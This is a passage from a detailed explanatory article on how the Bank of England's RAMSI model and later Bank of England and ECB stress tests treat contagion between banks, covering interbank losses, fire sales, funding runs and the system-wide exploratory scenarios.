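The third way is loss of confidence. Banks that resemble the failed bank receive points on the similarity indicator even if they never lent it money. The 2012 version measures resemblance by how closely the banks' share prices have moved together.

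The model then recalculates the surviving banks' scores and repeats the loop until no more banks reach 35 and fail. Losses on interbank loans are permanent, but security prices return to their earlier level by the next quarter, so the fire-sale losses disappear. Aikman and colleagues acknowledged that a slower recovery would do more damage and planned to allow for it.

At the end of the quarter, a surviving bank that made a profit buys assets, in the same proportions as it held at the end of 2007, until it is back at its target Tier 1 ratio. A bank whose costs exceed its income cannot sell assets or raise capital, so it has to borrow more. Real banks would cut back, which would make a funding crisis less likely for them but would also reduce lending to households and companies. Interest rates respond to the economy, but governments and central banks do not otherwise step in. Aikman and colleagues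 left rescues out partly because they are hard to predict, and partly to show what a crisis would look like without them.

### Three failures in one simulation

Aikman and colleagues took one extreme run apart to see how its failures happened. The scores below are theirs. (The three indicators that scored zero throughout are left out.)

| Indicator | Bank 1 | Bank 2 at first | Bank 2 after Bank 1 fails | Bank 3 at first | Bank 3 after Bank 1 fails | Bank 3 after Bank 2 fails |
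|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 ratio | 20.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Short-term funding mismatch | 2 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reliance on market funds | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Similarity to a troubled bank | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Interbank spread | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 41.5 | 26.5 | 35.5 | 26 | 33 | 38 |

Bank 1 fails because of its own losses and funding. Half of its 41.5 points come from a weakened capital ratio and another 11 from its reliance on market borrowing. Its capital ratio is still above the regulatory minimum of 4%, as were those of the other banks that defaulted for similar reasons, so it would have survived in the prototype, which looked only at capital. The economy contributed most to the failure, but the result also depends on the 10 points that every bank gets for the interbank spread. The modellers had fixed the path of that spread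 in advance, assuming a stressed market. Without those 10 points, Bank 1 would have scored 31.5 and stayed open, and no contagion would have followed.

Bank 2 crosses the limit purely because of lost confidence. It scores no points for its capital ratio before or after Bank 1 fails. It relies heavily on short-term funding, but its 26.5 points are still well short of the limit. It then gains 9 points for resembling Bank 1, which puts it half a point over.

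The cause of Bank 3's failure is less clear. In their summary, Aikman and colleagues attribute it to losses on interbank loans and to the fall in prices when the other two banks' securities went on sale. Bank 3 did suffer those losses, and it lost more on loans to Bank 2, relative to its capital, than any other bank. But in the table, the losses matter less than the summary implies. They weakened Bank 3's capital ratio by enough to add 2 points, while its similarity score rose by 3, which alone would have taken its total from 33 to 36. With the 2 points for losses but no similarity points at all, its total would have been 28.

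So loss of confidence contributed most to both contagious failures, while loans and fire sales contributed a little, at least in this run. The result therefore depends heavily on the similarity score, which is the least solid part of the model. Interbank loans appear in regulatory reports, and researchers have at least some data on fire sales, but how many points a bank should get for resembling a failed one is a matter of judgement. If Aikman and colleagues had given Bank 2 8 points instead of 9, it would have survived with a score of 34.5, and Bank 3 would probably have survived too. The run illustrates how fear could turn one failure into three, but it does not estimate how likely that would be. Aikman and colleagues stressed that their results were illustrative and did not represent their view of the real banks.

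### Why the outcomes have two peaks

The economic shocks in RAMSI follow a normal distribution, a bell curve with one peak. If banks merely passed these shocks on, the distribution of total bank profits would also have one peak, but the simulations produced two. Most runs ended with a healthy banking system and formed a large peak. A much smaller peak formed at much lower profits, where several banks had failed, and few runs fell in between.

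The gap arises because failure imposes large costs all at once. A bank that finishes a quarter on 34 points loses nothing extra, but one that finishes on 35 fails, loses a tenth of its assets, dumps its securities, defaults on other banks and frightens lenders to similar banks. Each further bank that fails adds its own bankruptcy costs, so a slightly worse economy can lead to a far worse outcome. Alessandri and colleagues explain that, past a certain point, extreme outcomes become relatively more likely than moderately bad ones. Jenkinson had found in 2007 that the Bank's tests lacked this kind of tipping point.

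Total bank assets drop whenever a bank fails because the model stops counting that bank, which could by itself have created the second peak. Alessandri and colleagues therefore also looked at the banks' average return on assets over the three years and found two peaks there too.

They also switched the contagion channels on and off, and found that interbank losses and fire sales did more damage together than either did alone. The prototype had only these two channels. In 18 of its 1,000 runs, at least one bank failed because of its own losses. With both channels on, at least three banks failed in all 18 runs, whether one or two banks had failed initially. With only one channel on, two further failures occurred in fewer than half of the cases.

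But those 18 runs depend on how Alessandri and colleagues modelled trading losses. When the prototype's banks had no gains or losses on trading, all of them stayed profitable even in the worst of the 1,000 economies. Alessandri and colleagues then set the sensitivity of trading assets to share prices and interest rates, partly so that some banks would fail and they could study what happened next. Under these settings, a 12% fall in share prices relative to trend, or a rise of two percentage points in interest rates, cost a bank 2.5% of its net trading assets. The second peak results from how the model treats failure and would probably appear under many settings, but its size, 18 runs in 1,000, is very weak evidence of how often a real crisis would happen.

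The same caution applies to a stress scenario run on the prototype. Share prices fell by an average of 10% in the first quarter, the interbank spread rose from 15 to 100 basis points, and more households and companies defaulted. Selling a tenth of the system's trading assets in a fire sale lowered their price by 12% instead of 8%. More banks failed than in the baseline, and in some runs six of the ten did. The damage was reduced because banks gradually raised the rates on their loans to cover the higher risk, and because the wider interbank spread was a cost to some banks but income to others.

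### What happened when the IMF came to London

The IMF regularly examines the financial systems of its largest members through its Financial Sector Assessment Program. For the 2011 British assessment, Bank of England staff ran RAMSI alongside an IMF model. Five banks (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander) ran the same scenarios through their internal models, overseen by the Financial Services Authority, then the British bank regulator.

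Instead of random draws, this exercise used paths that the IMF supplied for output, prices, unemployment, property and share prices, and interest rates. Bank staff filled in the remaining variables with other models. Burrows and colleagues focus on the harshest of the three stress scenarios, a severe double-dip recession in which foreign demand for British exports collapses as commodity prices jump. Output shrinks by 0.2% in 2011 and 2.6% in 2012 and barely grows in 2013, compared with growth of about 2% a year in the baseline. The IMF's *United Kingdom Stress Testing the Banking Sector Technical Note* (2011) covers the other two scenarios.

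Over the five years, the banks' combined profits were about £115 billion below the baseline, a shortfall of 60%. Higher loan losses made up the largest part, at £50 billion, and most of them came late, peaking in 2014. Trading income was £45 billion lower over the first three years, and interest income was more than £20 billion lower over the first two. The IMF also required the banks to write down their holdings of government and bank debt, which cost another £20 billion or more. In 2011 the five banks together made a small loss, about as bad as their result in 2008.

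Nevertheless, no bank's capital fell far enough to shut it out of funding markets or force it to sell assets, so the second-round losses in the test were zero. This didn't show that contagion was unlikely, because a bank in RAMSI does no harm to its neighbours until it reaches the threshold, however close to failure it is. Burrows and colleagues recognised as a limitation that the feedback effects often do not occur at all unless the scenario is severe enough and some bank starts out weak. The comparison with 2008 also needs care, because contagion depends more on the weakest banks than on the total across banks, and in that year two of the five banks made large losses while profits merely dipped at the others.

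Much of the first-round result did not come from RAMSI's equations either. The model used a rating formula to connect a bank's troubles to its borrowing costs, which is one of the first links in the chain towards a funding crisis. When staff tested the model, it could not generate a rise in funding costs nearly as large as the one in the financial crisis. They therefore overrode the formula and set the rise by judgement at 40 to 90 basis points, with the weakest banks paying most. They based these figures on how spreads had moved as growth fell between 2008 and 2010.

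Trading income needed similar treatment because RAMSI's equation for it had done badly on the crisis years, especially on complex securities. Staff followed the IMF's guidance and tied trading income to economic growth, drawing on the last recession. When applying RAMSI more generally, they also tended to replace its forecasts of credit losses abroad, because the data were too poor for reliable forecasts.

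The banks' own stress tests gave a partial check on RAMSI's results. Relative to each test's baseline, capital ratios fell by broadly similar amounts, though slightly more in RAMSI, particularly in 2013. Burrows and colleagues found this reassuring but said they could not tell whether the results matched because both sets of models captured the same weaknesses or by chance. Some of the similarity was probably built in, because both used the same scenario and Bank staff took their treatment of trading income from the guidelines written for the banks. The comparison could not confirm anything about contagion, because the banks' models did not include it and RAMSI's contagion loop had not run.

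The test did identify some real weak points, showing that banks would suffer from a long period of expensive market funding and from write-downs on government debt. Within months of its publication, investors were worrying about British banks' lending to certain European governments. The test also showed surprisingly little danger from ordinary loan losses in a worldwide recession. *RAMSI* (2012), a shorter Bank of England article on the same test, suggests that the banks might have set aside enough money in advance or that the model might have understated the losses, but Bank staff could not say which.

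### What the modellers wanted to fix

RAMSI's modellers acknowledged that it was far from finished. Several of its faults come from the simple rules that its banks follow. In 2012, the banks were still passive. They did not look ahead, and they sold assets in a hurry only after they had failed. Real banks sell to avoid failing, which may hurt other banks long before any bank defaults. In 2009, Alessandri and colleagues had planned to model this defensive selling, along with the hoarding of cash, and Aikman and colleagues still listed it as a substantial task ahead. They also planned to let retail depositors gradually withdraw up to 5% of their deposits between the 25-point and 35-point thresholds, with the money moving to safe banks, meaning those with fewer than five points.

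Burrows and colleagues also warned that the equations, which summarise how banks' income and losses have moved with the economy in the past, may break down in periods of extreme stress, the very conditions a stress test examines. They trusted the equations for British loans more than those for loans abroad. They also noted that a test of a worldwide recession reveals little about a slump in one region, and intended to look at severe downturns in Asia and South America.

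The largest gap in RAMSI was the missing link from banks back to the economy. When banks fail or cut their lending, companies and households suffer, which causes further loan losses at the banks. All three versions leave this feedback out, and the modellers listed it as future work each time. Alessandri and colleagues explained in 2009 that it is hard to add because the statistical model of the economy probably captures part of it already. Past recessions include the damage that banks did, and separating the two effects is difficult.

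Burrows and colleagues proposed triggering the contagion loop's effects in stages, so that a bank could begin to hurt others before it failed. They hoped this would help them find more of the scenarios that lead to a crisis.

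## What did the Bank of England use after RAMSI?

The Bank of England did not replace RAMSI with a single model. From 2014 it relied on stress tests in which all the major banks ran the same scenario at the same time, while its researchers studied contagion in separate papers. Those papers suggest that defaults on loans between large British banks had become a minor danger and that forced asset sales mattered more. But every model relied on assumptions about how firms would behave in a crisis, so in 2023 the Bank asked roughly 50 firms what they would do.

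### Contagion in the regular tests

The Bank launched its first public stress test of the major banks in 2014. Benjamin, a Bank executive, recalled in *The future of stress testing* that one of the Financial Policy Committee's first priorities was to finish rebuilding the banks' capital after the crisis, and that stress testing was key to this. By 2019, the Bank described the tests as its primary way of assessing the health of the banks, individually and together (Bank of England, 2019).

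In these tests, the banks project their own losses, and Bank staff check these projections against their own estimates and adjust them where they see a need. Any estimate of contagion has to come from the Bank.

It is unclear what happened to RAMSI. A 2016 IMF note on British stress testing still includes the model in its list of abbreviations, but the Bank's account of its 2025 test mentions only "modelling and analysis performed within the Bank". *Making sense of stress testing*, a summary by the consultancy Jaywing of plans the Bank published in October 2015, reported that the Bank still wanted to improve its modelling of systemic risk and amplification. Some of that work reached the tests. *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) lists the Bank among the authorities that had built amplification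 risks into their existing tests. The paper does not quantify the effect, and it is hard to establish how much it changed the published results.

The Bank now runs the full test every other year, starting in 2025. That year's test covered seven banking groups, which provide 75% of lending to the British economy. In the scenario, output falls by 5%, unemployment rises to 8.5% and house prices fall by 28%. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) shows the banks' combined CET1 ratio falling from 14.5% to 11.0% in the first year. Bad loans lower the ratio by 3.3 percentage points and trading losses by 2.0, while items such as misconduct costs lower it by smaller amounts. The banks' income partly offsets these losses. The report's breakdown has no line for contagion between banks.

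Two of the other lines could still include losses from the failure of other financial firms. Trading losses include the default of "selected vulnerable counterparties". Bad loans total £112 billion over five years, and the categories that the Bank lists separately add up to about £109 billion. That leaves roughly £3 billion for other loans, including those to financial institutions, governments and housing associations. The report does not describe a loop that works out who fails next in either case.

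A loop that counted only defaults would have added no losses anyway, as in RAMSI's 2011 test, because no bank fell below its minimum requirements. Santander UK came closest, with its leverage ratio (capital as a share of all assets, without risk weights) falling to 3.9% against a minimum of 3.3%. A model that also counted revaluation could have produced some second-round losses, since every bank ended the first year weaker than it began.

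Amplification may instead enter through the scenario. The Bank wanted the 2025 market shock to be consistent with what it had learned from asking the 50 firms, according to its *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025). In the scenario, British share prices fall by 48% and American ones by 57%. If those falls already allow for forced selling, adding a fire-sale module would count the same losses twice. But a price path fixed in advance cannot show which firms' sales cause the damage, or what would happen if those firms held more capital.

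### Why interbank losses became negligible

*The decline of solvency contagion risk* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence on loans between British banks. Solvency contagion means the losses that a bank causes its creditors by failing or by looking more likely to fail. The study used the actual exposures between British banks from 2008 to 2015, whereas the DebtRank test of European banks had to estimate the exposure matrix.

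The model counts revaluation losses as well as losses from defaults. Even so, contagion fell markedly after the peak of the crisis and became negligible.

By then, banks had more capital and had lent one another less. Either change makes the loans smaller relative to the capital that has to absorb losses on them. The researchers calculated how much each cause contributed to the change in losses, and so identified the main one in each year.

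In some cases, though, a rise in the banks' total capital increased contagion losses. In the earlier example, the fictional banks A, B and C had capital of 4, 6 and 10, and a loss of 2 at A led to a total loss of 10.1 at a loss given default of 60%. Suppose A instead has capital of 3 and C has 15, so the total rises from 20 to 24. The same loss of 2 now wipes out two-thirds of A's capital instead of half. B writes off 4 instead of 3, C writes off 6.8 instead of 5.1, and the total loss rises to 12.8. The extra capital went to C, which owes nobody anything, while A, whose losses spread to the other banks, became weaker.

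Limits on large exposures and requirements to post collateral, introduced after the crisis, have also made direct contagion less likely, according to earlier work cited in *Measuring the stability of the banking system* (Covi and Škrinjarić, 2025). But the finding of negligible risk applies only to losses on loans between banks.

### Several channels and several kinds of firm

Farmer and colleagues built a framework in which different kinds of firm can harm each other in several ways at once. They describe any financial system with five building blocks: institutions, contracts, markets, constraints and behaviour. For example, a hedge fund (an institution) might borrow from a bank against government bonds (a contract), and the price of those bonds depends on a market. The fund must keep enough collateral with the bank, which is a constraint. If the bonds fall in price, the fund has to choose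 what to sell first, and that choice is its behaviour. Its sales move prices, other firms reach their own constraints and respond, and the simulation continues.

They applied the framework to Europe, taking first-round losses from the European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test. Their own model of what followed included banks, investment funds and hedge funds. Trouble could spread through defaults, asset sales, withdrawn funding and margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral after prices have moved. They measured systemic risk as the average share of banks that failed, counting only simulations in which at least 5% failed.

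Up to five times as many banks failed when the channels interacted as when Farmer and colleagues ran each channel separately and added up the failures. RAMSI's prototype had given a similar result with only two channels. Losses on claims did the most damage when firms could sell their assets easily. When selling was harder, asset sales did the most damage and made the other channels worse. Leaving out the funds changed the estimated risk, so a test of banks alone could miss part of it.

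The same official result could therefore describe a stable or an unstable system, depending on how strongly the system amplified shocks. That amplification depended partly on whether banks were willing to use their capital buffers, the capital they hold above the minimum to absorb losses in bad times.

Bank A from the first section has capital of 5 against risk-weighted assets of 50, a ratio of 10%. If it loses 1, the ratio drops to 8%. If the minimum is 7%, A can accept the lower ratio, as regulators intend. But to return to 10% without new capital, it has to cut its risk-weighted assets from 50 to 40. Selling government bonds would not help, because their risk weight is zero, so A has to sell other assets or lend less. If many banks do this at once, prices fall, and the new losses may push more banks to sell.

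Real banks seem reluctant to run down their buffers. According to the Bank of England, evidence from the Covid pandemic suggests that cutting a buffer that authorities can lower in a crisis supported lending, but that banks were less willing to use their other buffers.

Farmer and colleagues also found that regulators could severely underestimate how large buffers need to be if they ignore contagion. Their conclusions held when they varied the initial shock, the effect of sales on prices, the firms' behaviour and the number of channels. The model leaves out a major source of damage, which is banks cutting their lending to households and businesses. They say they left this out because markets move faster than lending does, and because official tests generally either hold balance sheets fixed or, like the Bank of England's, require banks to keep lending.

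### From solvency and liquidity to a probability of failure

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, failed in March 2023 because its assets had lost value and customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, almost a quarter of its funding. The bank sold $21 billion of government securities to repay them and lost $1.8 billion on the sale, which frightened the remaining depositors. Covi and Škrinjarić open their paper with this case because neither weakness alone would have brought the bank down. Stress tests usually treat solvency (whether a bank's assets cover its debts) and liquidity separately, but Covi and Škrinjarić's model combines them.

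They assembled detailed supervisory records of what the seven major British banks had lent, held and borrowed in each quarter from the start of 2015 to the start of 2024. Each simulation then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Borrowers default at random. Each has its own probability of default, but the draws are correlated, so defaults tend to cluster as they do in recessions. Securities lose value as well.
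2. Each bank's operating income absorbs some of the losses. The worse the simulation, the less income there is.
3. Depositors and other lenders withdraw money in the same simulation. Some of the firms that have borrowed from a bank also keep deposits there, so the two kinds of shock can arrive together.
4. A bank that breaches its capital or leverage buffers suffers a run by its short-term lenders, including other banks and financial companies. It looks for replacement funding, at a price that rises as the bank weakens and as markets grow more distressed.
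5. Banks that cannot get enough funding sell securities. They also sell if losses push their leverage well outside its usual range or if their cash falls too far below target. The sales lower prices for all the banks.
6. The model then counts the banks that have breached their regulatory minimums and treats them as having defaulted.

A bank's one-year probability of default is the share of simulations in which it fails. Weighted by bank size, this probability averages 0.43% before banks react to the initial shock and 0.7% after runs, funding costs and forced sales are included. Covi and Škrinjarić attribute about a third of the default risk to this amplification, presumably averaging the share differently, since the two averages imply nearer two-fifths. The weighted probability peaked at 1.2% in early 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and had fallen to 0.3% by early 2024.

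Covi and Škrinjarić, summarising their paper, translate the 0.7% annual default probability into one default every 143 years for an average bank. With seven banks, the model implies roughly one failure every 20 years, although in practice failures would probably come in clusters.

In the worst 1% of outcomes, direct credit and market losses from the initial shock averaged about £87 billion, or 69% of the total. Fire sales were the second-largest source of losses at £23 billion, or 18%, and their share ranged from 15% to 28% depending partly on which securities the banks held. Selling assets also lowers a bank's leverage, and in some simulations this benefit outweighed the damage from lower prices.

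Liquidity mattered little, because British banks held so much cash that few ran out. Most failing banks breached their capital and leverage minimums together. Funding outflows at the 99th percentile shrank from 10% of withdrawable deposits in 2015 to 6% in 2024. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank lost almost a quarter of its funding in one day, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. In a scenario like the 2008 crisis, outflows in the model could reach £850 billion, the amount assumed in the international liquidity rule for a 30-day crisis.

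The model can also estimate a policy's effect by simulating history without it. In 2020 the authorities restricted banks' dividends to preserve their capital. The model estimates that without those restrictions, the average probability of default over 2020 and 2021 would have been about 32 basis points higher. The researchers also simulated a severe recession matching the Bank's 2024 desk-based test, which raised the probability from 0.31% to 2.5%. Amplification raised it by only 15% in this scenario, perhaps because direct losses alone were enough to sink a bank in many of the simulations.

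None of the seven banks failed in those years, so the probabilities can't be checked against actual defaults. Covi and Škrinjarić compare them with estimates derived from share prices. In normal times, these estimates match the probabilities calculated before banks' reactions are included, but they rise much further during stress. Covi and Škrinjarić take this to mean that markets overshoot. It could also mean that investors saw dangers missing from the model, though the banks survived the pandemic. The reactions in steps 4 and 5 follow rules of thumb that the researchers chose, partly based on past estimates. The Bank publishes papers like this one, and the framework by Farmer and colleagues, as research in progress, not as its own policy.

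### Asking 50 firms what they would do

The system-wide exploratory scenario used answers from the firms themselves instead of such rules. The Bank of England judged that earlier system-wide models had limited influence on policy partly because they struggled to capture complex behaviour in a crisis. Its ordinary tests involved real firms but covered one sector at a time. The exercise combined the models' system-wide coverage with the participation of real firms, much as Haldane had proposed in 2009.

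The Bank recruited large banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. The participants accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (British government bonds) in 2023. The Bank also spoke to about 20 firms outside the exercise. The Bank was not testing whether any individual firm would survive.

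In the scenario, which the Bank sent out in November 2023, a geopolitical crisis hits world markets for ten business days. Gilt yields rise by 115 basis points, and the extra yield investors demand on corporate bonds rises by 130 basis points. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so holders of these bonds lose money. A medium-sized hedge fund also defaults. The exercise used firms' positions as of 31 October 2023.

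In the first round, non-bank firms worked out the effect day by day and explained how they would respond and why. Banks reported how they would treat their clients and how much they would buy or sell. All participants estimated the margin they would pay or receive. Bank of England staff added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and looked for cases where one firm was counting on another to do something the other firm did not intend to do.

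Staff then met the participants to discuss the findings. For the second round, they made the scenario worse to reflect the first-round answers, with a further fall in corporate bond prices, tighter lending and less opportunity to hedge. They asked how the firms' plans would change and what the firms would do under other conditions, for instance if banks had to cut their lending to clients.

#### Lending dried up where funds expected to find it

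Non-bank firms faced margin calls of about £94 billion. Nearly all fell on pension schemes, insurers and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to help pension schemes match their assets to the pensions they have promised. In autumn 2022, margin calls on LDI funds had set off a spiral of gilt sales. This time the firms met most of the calls by pledging bonds, because many had built up larger buffers since then.

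The funds had trouble borrowing. Many raise cash through repo, selling a bond and agreeing to buy it back later at a slightly higher price, so the bond serves as security for a loan. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. Banks mostly agreed to renew existing repo, but they would have lent more to fewer than a fifth of the participating clients.

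The banks had the capacity to lend, and several drew a total of £20 billion from the Bank of England's own facilities. They held back on lending mainly because they worried that clients might fail, as one hedge fund already had in the scenario. Many also raised the haircut, the gap between a bond's value and the amount they will lend against it, often to double its starting level. Each bank was being prudent, but the funds had assumed in their plans that banks would behave differently.

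That mismatch did limited harm in the exercise because the funds needed little extra repo and had other sources of cash. With smaller buffers, they might have had to sell assets, or might have sold them as a precaution once they realised that nobody would lend.

#### Forced selling overwhelmed one market but not the other

LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their buffers. The schemes had often agreed in advance which assets to sell, and the managers making the sales had little discretion to change the plan when prices dropped. These and other sales had very different effects in the two bond markets. The figures are the Bank's estimates for the whole market, rounded to the nearest £0.5 billion.

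| Sales, in billions of pounds | Gilts | Sterling corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Pension schemes and LDI funds | 1.5 | 4 |
| Insurers | – | 1.5 |
| Funds, on behalf of other investors | 3.5 | 1 |
| Banks | – | 1 |

Banks and hedge funds bought the gilts, and prices settled after the initial shock. Corporate bonds had too few buyers. Dealer banks were prepared to take about £4 billion of them, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled in the first round. When the Bank lowered prices further in the second round, some insurers and pension schemes bought bonds, but about £2 billion remained unsold. The Bank calls this a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers arrive within days but buyers need weeks or months to study the market and raise money.

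Unlike the models, the exercise found no sign of a self-feeding loop in corporate bonds. The financial system made the original shock worse, but lower prices led to few additional sales, since most sellers were raising a fixed amount of cash or getting rid of particular bonds, whatever the price.

#### How far the answers hold

The calm in the gilt market was fragile. Sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to take before widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. The calm also depended on the starting date. Hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market in October 2023, but a year later they were borrowing around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that, with those later positions, a similar shock and a 10% cut in repo to hedge funds could add as much as £5 billion of gilt sales, more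 than doubling the total. By November 2025 the borrowing was close to £100 billion, and a small number of funds accounted for over 90% of it.

The second doubt is whether the firms' answers were reliable. The firms described what they would do in an imaginary crisis, to authorities that in many cases supervise them. The Bank accepted that decision makers at banks might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis. Firms were also poor at predicting some simple things. Clearing members, the firms that deal directly with central counterparties, estimated how much extra initial margin (a deposit against possible future losses) they would have to pay. Their median estimate was nine times the central counterparties' own figure. They had assumed that margin would rise as sharply as in recent crises.

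The two-week scenario was also too short to test banks' loan books, because it ended before borrowers would start to default. The Bank therefore treats the results as evidence about behaviour and interactions, and puts less weight on the exact amounts.

### The second exercise

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second system-wide exercise, on private markets, which covers a long recession. Global assets in private equity (funds that buy companies) and private credit (funds that lend to them) grew from about $3 trillion to $11 trillion in a decade, according to the Bank. These markets have not yet been through a broad economic downturn at anything near their present size.

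In June 2026 the Bank sent participants the scenario, a worldwide recession lasting five years. Share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), which also reports that there are more than 40 participants. The exercise will again have two rounds so that the Bank can account for how firms' responses interact, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025).

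Participation is voluntary for some of the most important firms. The Bank does not regulate private equity or investment funds and cannot compel them to take part, but Blackstone, Carlyle, Apollo and other large managers agreed to, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*. Results are due in early 2027.

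## How does the European Central Bank add contagion to its stress tests?

The European Central Bank (ECB) adds contagion after the main test has finished. In the EU-wide stress test, the European Banking Authority sets a scenario and a common method, and the banks calculate their own losses. The method holds each bank's balance sheet constant for three years, so a bank replaces every loan that matures with an identical one. Banks in the test cannot sell off assets, cut lending or refuse to renew a loan to another bank. ECB staff then feed the banks' results into their own models, in which banks can do some of those things.

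In the models that ECB staff published in 2017, 2019 and 2025, contagion lowered the average CET1 ratio by 6 to 175 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The scenarios and banks differed, but much of that range is probably because the models treat banks as having defaulted at different points.

| | 2017 toolkit (STAMP€) | 2019 macroprudential test | 2025 ISA tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide test it extends | 2016 | 2018 | 2025 |
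| Firms | 37 banks | 91 banks, linked to others worldwide | 96 banks, 21,000 investment funds, insurers |
| Who has lent to whom | simulated | reported large exposures | reported exposures and holdings |
| A bank defaults when its CET1 ratio is below | 6% | its full requirement, with buffers and guidance | 4.5% |
| Extra fall in the CET1 ratio | 6 basis points (median) | 75 or 175 basis points | 29 basis points |

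### Simulating a network that the data don't show

Dees, Henry and Martin (2017), in *STAMP€*, collected the ECB's top-down models in one book. Hałaj wrote its chapter on interbank contagion. He used Eisenberg and Noe's clearing calculation, in which each bank either pays its debts in full or hands over what it has, and needed only three figures for each bank:

money available before other banks repay = capital + debts to other banks − claims on other banks

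For the fictional Bank A from the first section, that is 5 + 15 − 10 = 10. This matches its balance sheet, since its 90 of assets outside the interbank market leave 10 after it repays depositors their 80.

Any bank whose capital ratio falls below a threshold in the scenario defaults on its interbank debts, even though a bank with a ratio of 4% still owns more than it owes. The calculation then finds which other banks default as a result.

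The stress test data showed how much each bank had lent to banks in selected countries, but not which banks had borrowed the money. Reports of large exposures could not supply this information, partly because different banks sometimes reported the same borrower under different names. Hałaj therefore simulated the network. He drew up a "probability map" from published figures on where banks lend. If banks in one country make 60% of their loans to banks at home, a loan by any of them has a 60% chance of going to a domestic bank. He separated banks with mainly domestic business from those with more than a quarter of their exposures in other EU countries, and averaged the probabilities within each group. He then generated 20,000 possible networks and ran the contagion calculation on each. With 100 banks, this took about 20 minutes per scenario.

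The resulting distribution shows how much the outcome depends on who had lent to whom. It doesn't show how likely a crisis is, because all 20,000 runs use the same scenario.

The contagion effects were small. In the 2016 EU-wide test, the scenario alone lowered the combined CET1 ratio of the 37 largest euro area banks by 390 basis points, from about 13.0% to 9.1%. Contagion lowered it by another 6 basis points in the median simulated network, and by more than 20 in fewer than 2.5% of networks. Hałaj also tried five scenarios of his own. In three, contagion was close to zero in almost every network because the banks that fell short were not large enough borrowers to bring down others. Even in the worst network of the worst scenario, contagion lowered the ratio by only about 30 basis points.

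The ECB staff who ran the 2016 exercise called their method highly conservative, because it ignored collateral and the junior debt that would absorb losses before interbank lenders did. But the sample contained only the largest and strongest banks, and the model did not include panic.

#### Why fire sales added so little

Hałaj also let banks sell securities, and considered two rules for how much they sell. A bank might sell just enough to replace the cash that other banks had failed to repay, or it might try to keep its assets at a fixed multiple of its capital, which requires far larger sales. Bank A has assets of 100 and capital of 5, a multiple of 20. If it loses 1, its capital falls to 4, and it has to sell 19 of its remaining 99 in assets to get back to a multiple of 20.

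The sales lower prices according to this formula:

new price = old price × e^(−α × amount sold ÷ total held by the banks)

The constant α came from estimates of how far trades of €1 billion had moved government bond prices. In this formula, each extra sale lowers the price slightly less than the one before, whereas in RAMSI it lowers it slightly more. If selling some amount lowers the price by 4%, selling ten times as much lowers it by about 34% here and by 48% in RAMSI. Fire sales added at most a few basis points to Hałaj's estimates. He warned that the model treated them mechanically and left out herding, in which investors sell because others are selling.

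The toolkit had a separate model for losses that spread beyond banks through shareholdings. When banks lose capital, their shares lose value, and so do the shares of firms that hold them. In the 2016 exercise, investment funds and pension funds lost the most, up to about a tenth of their financial assets. That calculation treated each sector of the economy as a single block, so it couldn't show which funds would have to sell.

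### Letting banks cut their lending

*Macroprudential stress test of the euro area banking system* (Budnik, Balatti and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that banks' balance sheets stay constant. Its model links the economies of 19 countries to the accounts of 91 banks, which hold roughly 70% of euro area banking assets. Each quarter, the scenario weakens the economy and the banks lose money. They respond by lending less, charging more for loans and paying smaller dividends. If they cut lending by more than they would in normal times, the shortage of credit further shocks the economy in the next quarter.

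A bank may lend less because it doesn't want to lend or because its customers don't want to borrow. To separate the two, the researchers compared banks that lend in the same country. Weaker demand for loans there should affect all the banks, so differences in loan growth reflect the banks themselves. The researchers found that banks with too little capital cut lending disproportionately, especially to companies and to borrowers abroad.

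Over the three years of the 2018 adverse scenario, lending to households and companies shrinks by 11%, whereas it grows by 9% in the baseline. The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 14.4% to 11.2%. Banks lose €35 billion more capital than they would with constant balance sheets, yet their capital ratios end up higher because they have fewer loans to hold capital against. A supervisor who looked only at the ratio would conclude that letting banks react made the outcome milder, and would miss the harm to borrowers from reduced lending.

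In this model, second-round effects do most of their damage in the wider economy. Output contracts by 2.4% over the three years in the official scenario, and by a further 1.6 percentage points when the researchers add the credit crunch. They treat the two results as lower and upper bounds because the official scenario may already include some of the banks' reaction.

#### Losing money and funding at the same time

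The economic model has no direct links between banks, so Budnik and colleagues used a separate contagion model, described in their third appendix. Its exposure matrix uses real data from reports of claims larger than 10% of a bank's eligible capital, and covers €2.4 trillion of exposures among 2,830 banking groups worldwide.

A bank in distress hurts others in two ways. It defaults on its unsecured debts, and it takes back money that it has lent for less than 30 days. A bank that loses funding uses its spare cash first and then sells assets at a discount. It falls into distress itself if

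credit losses + fire-sale losses > capital above the threshold

and the fire-sale losses are

discount ÷ (1 − discount) × (funding withdrawn − spare cash)

up to the point where the bank has nothing left to sell.

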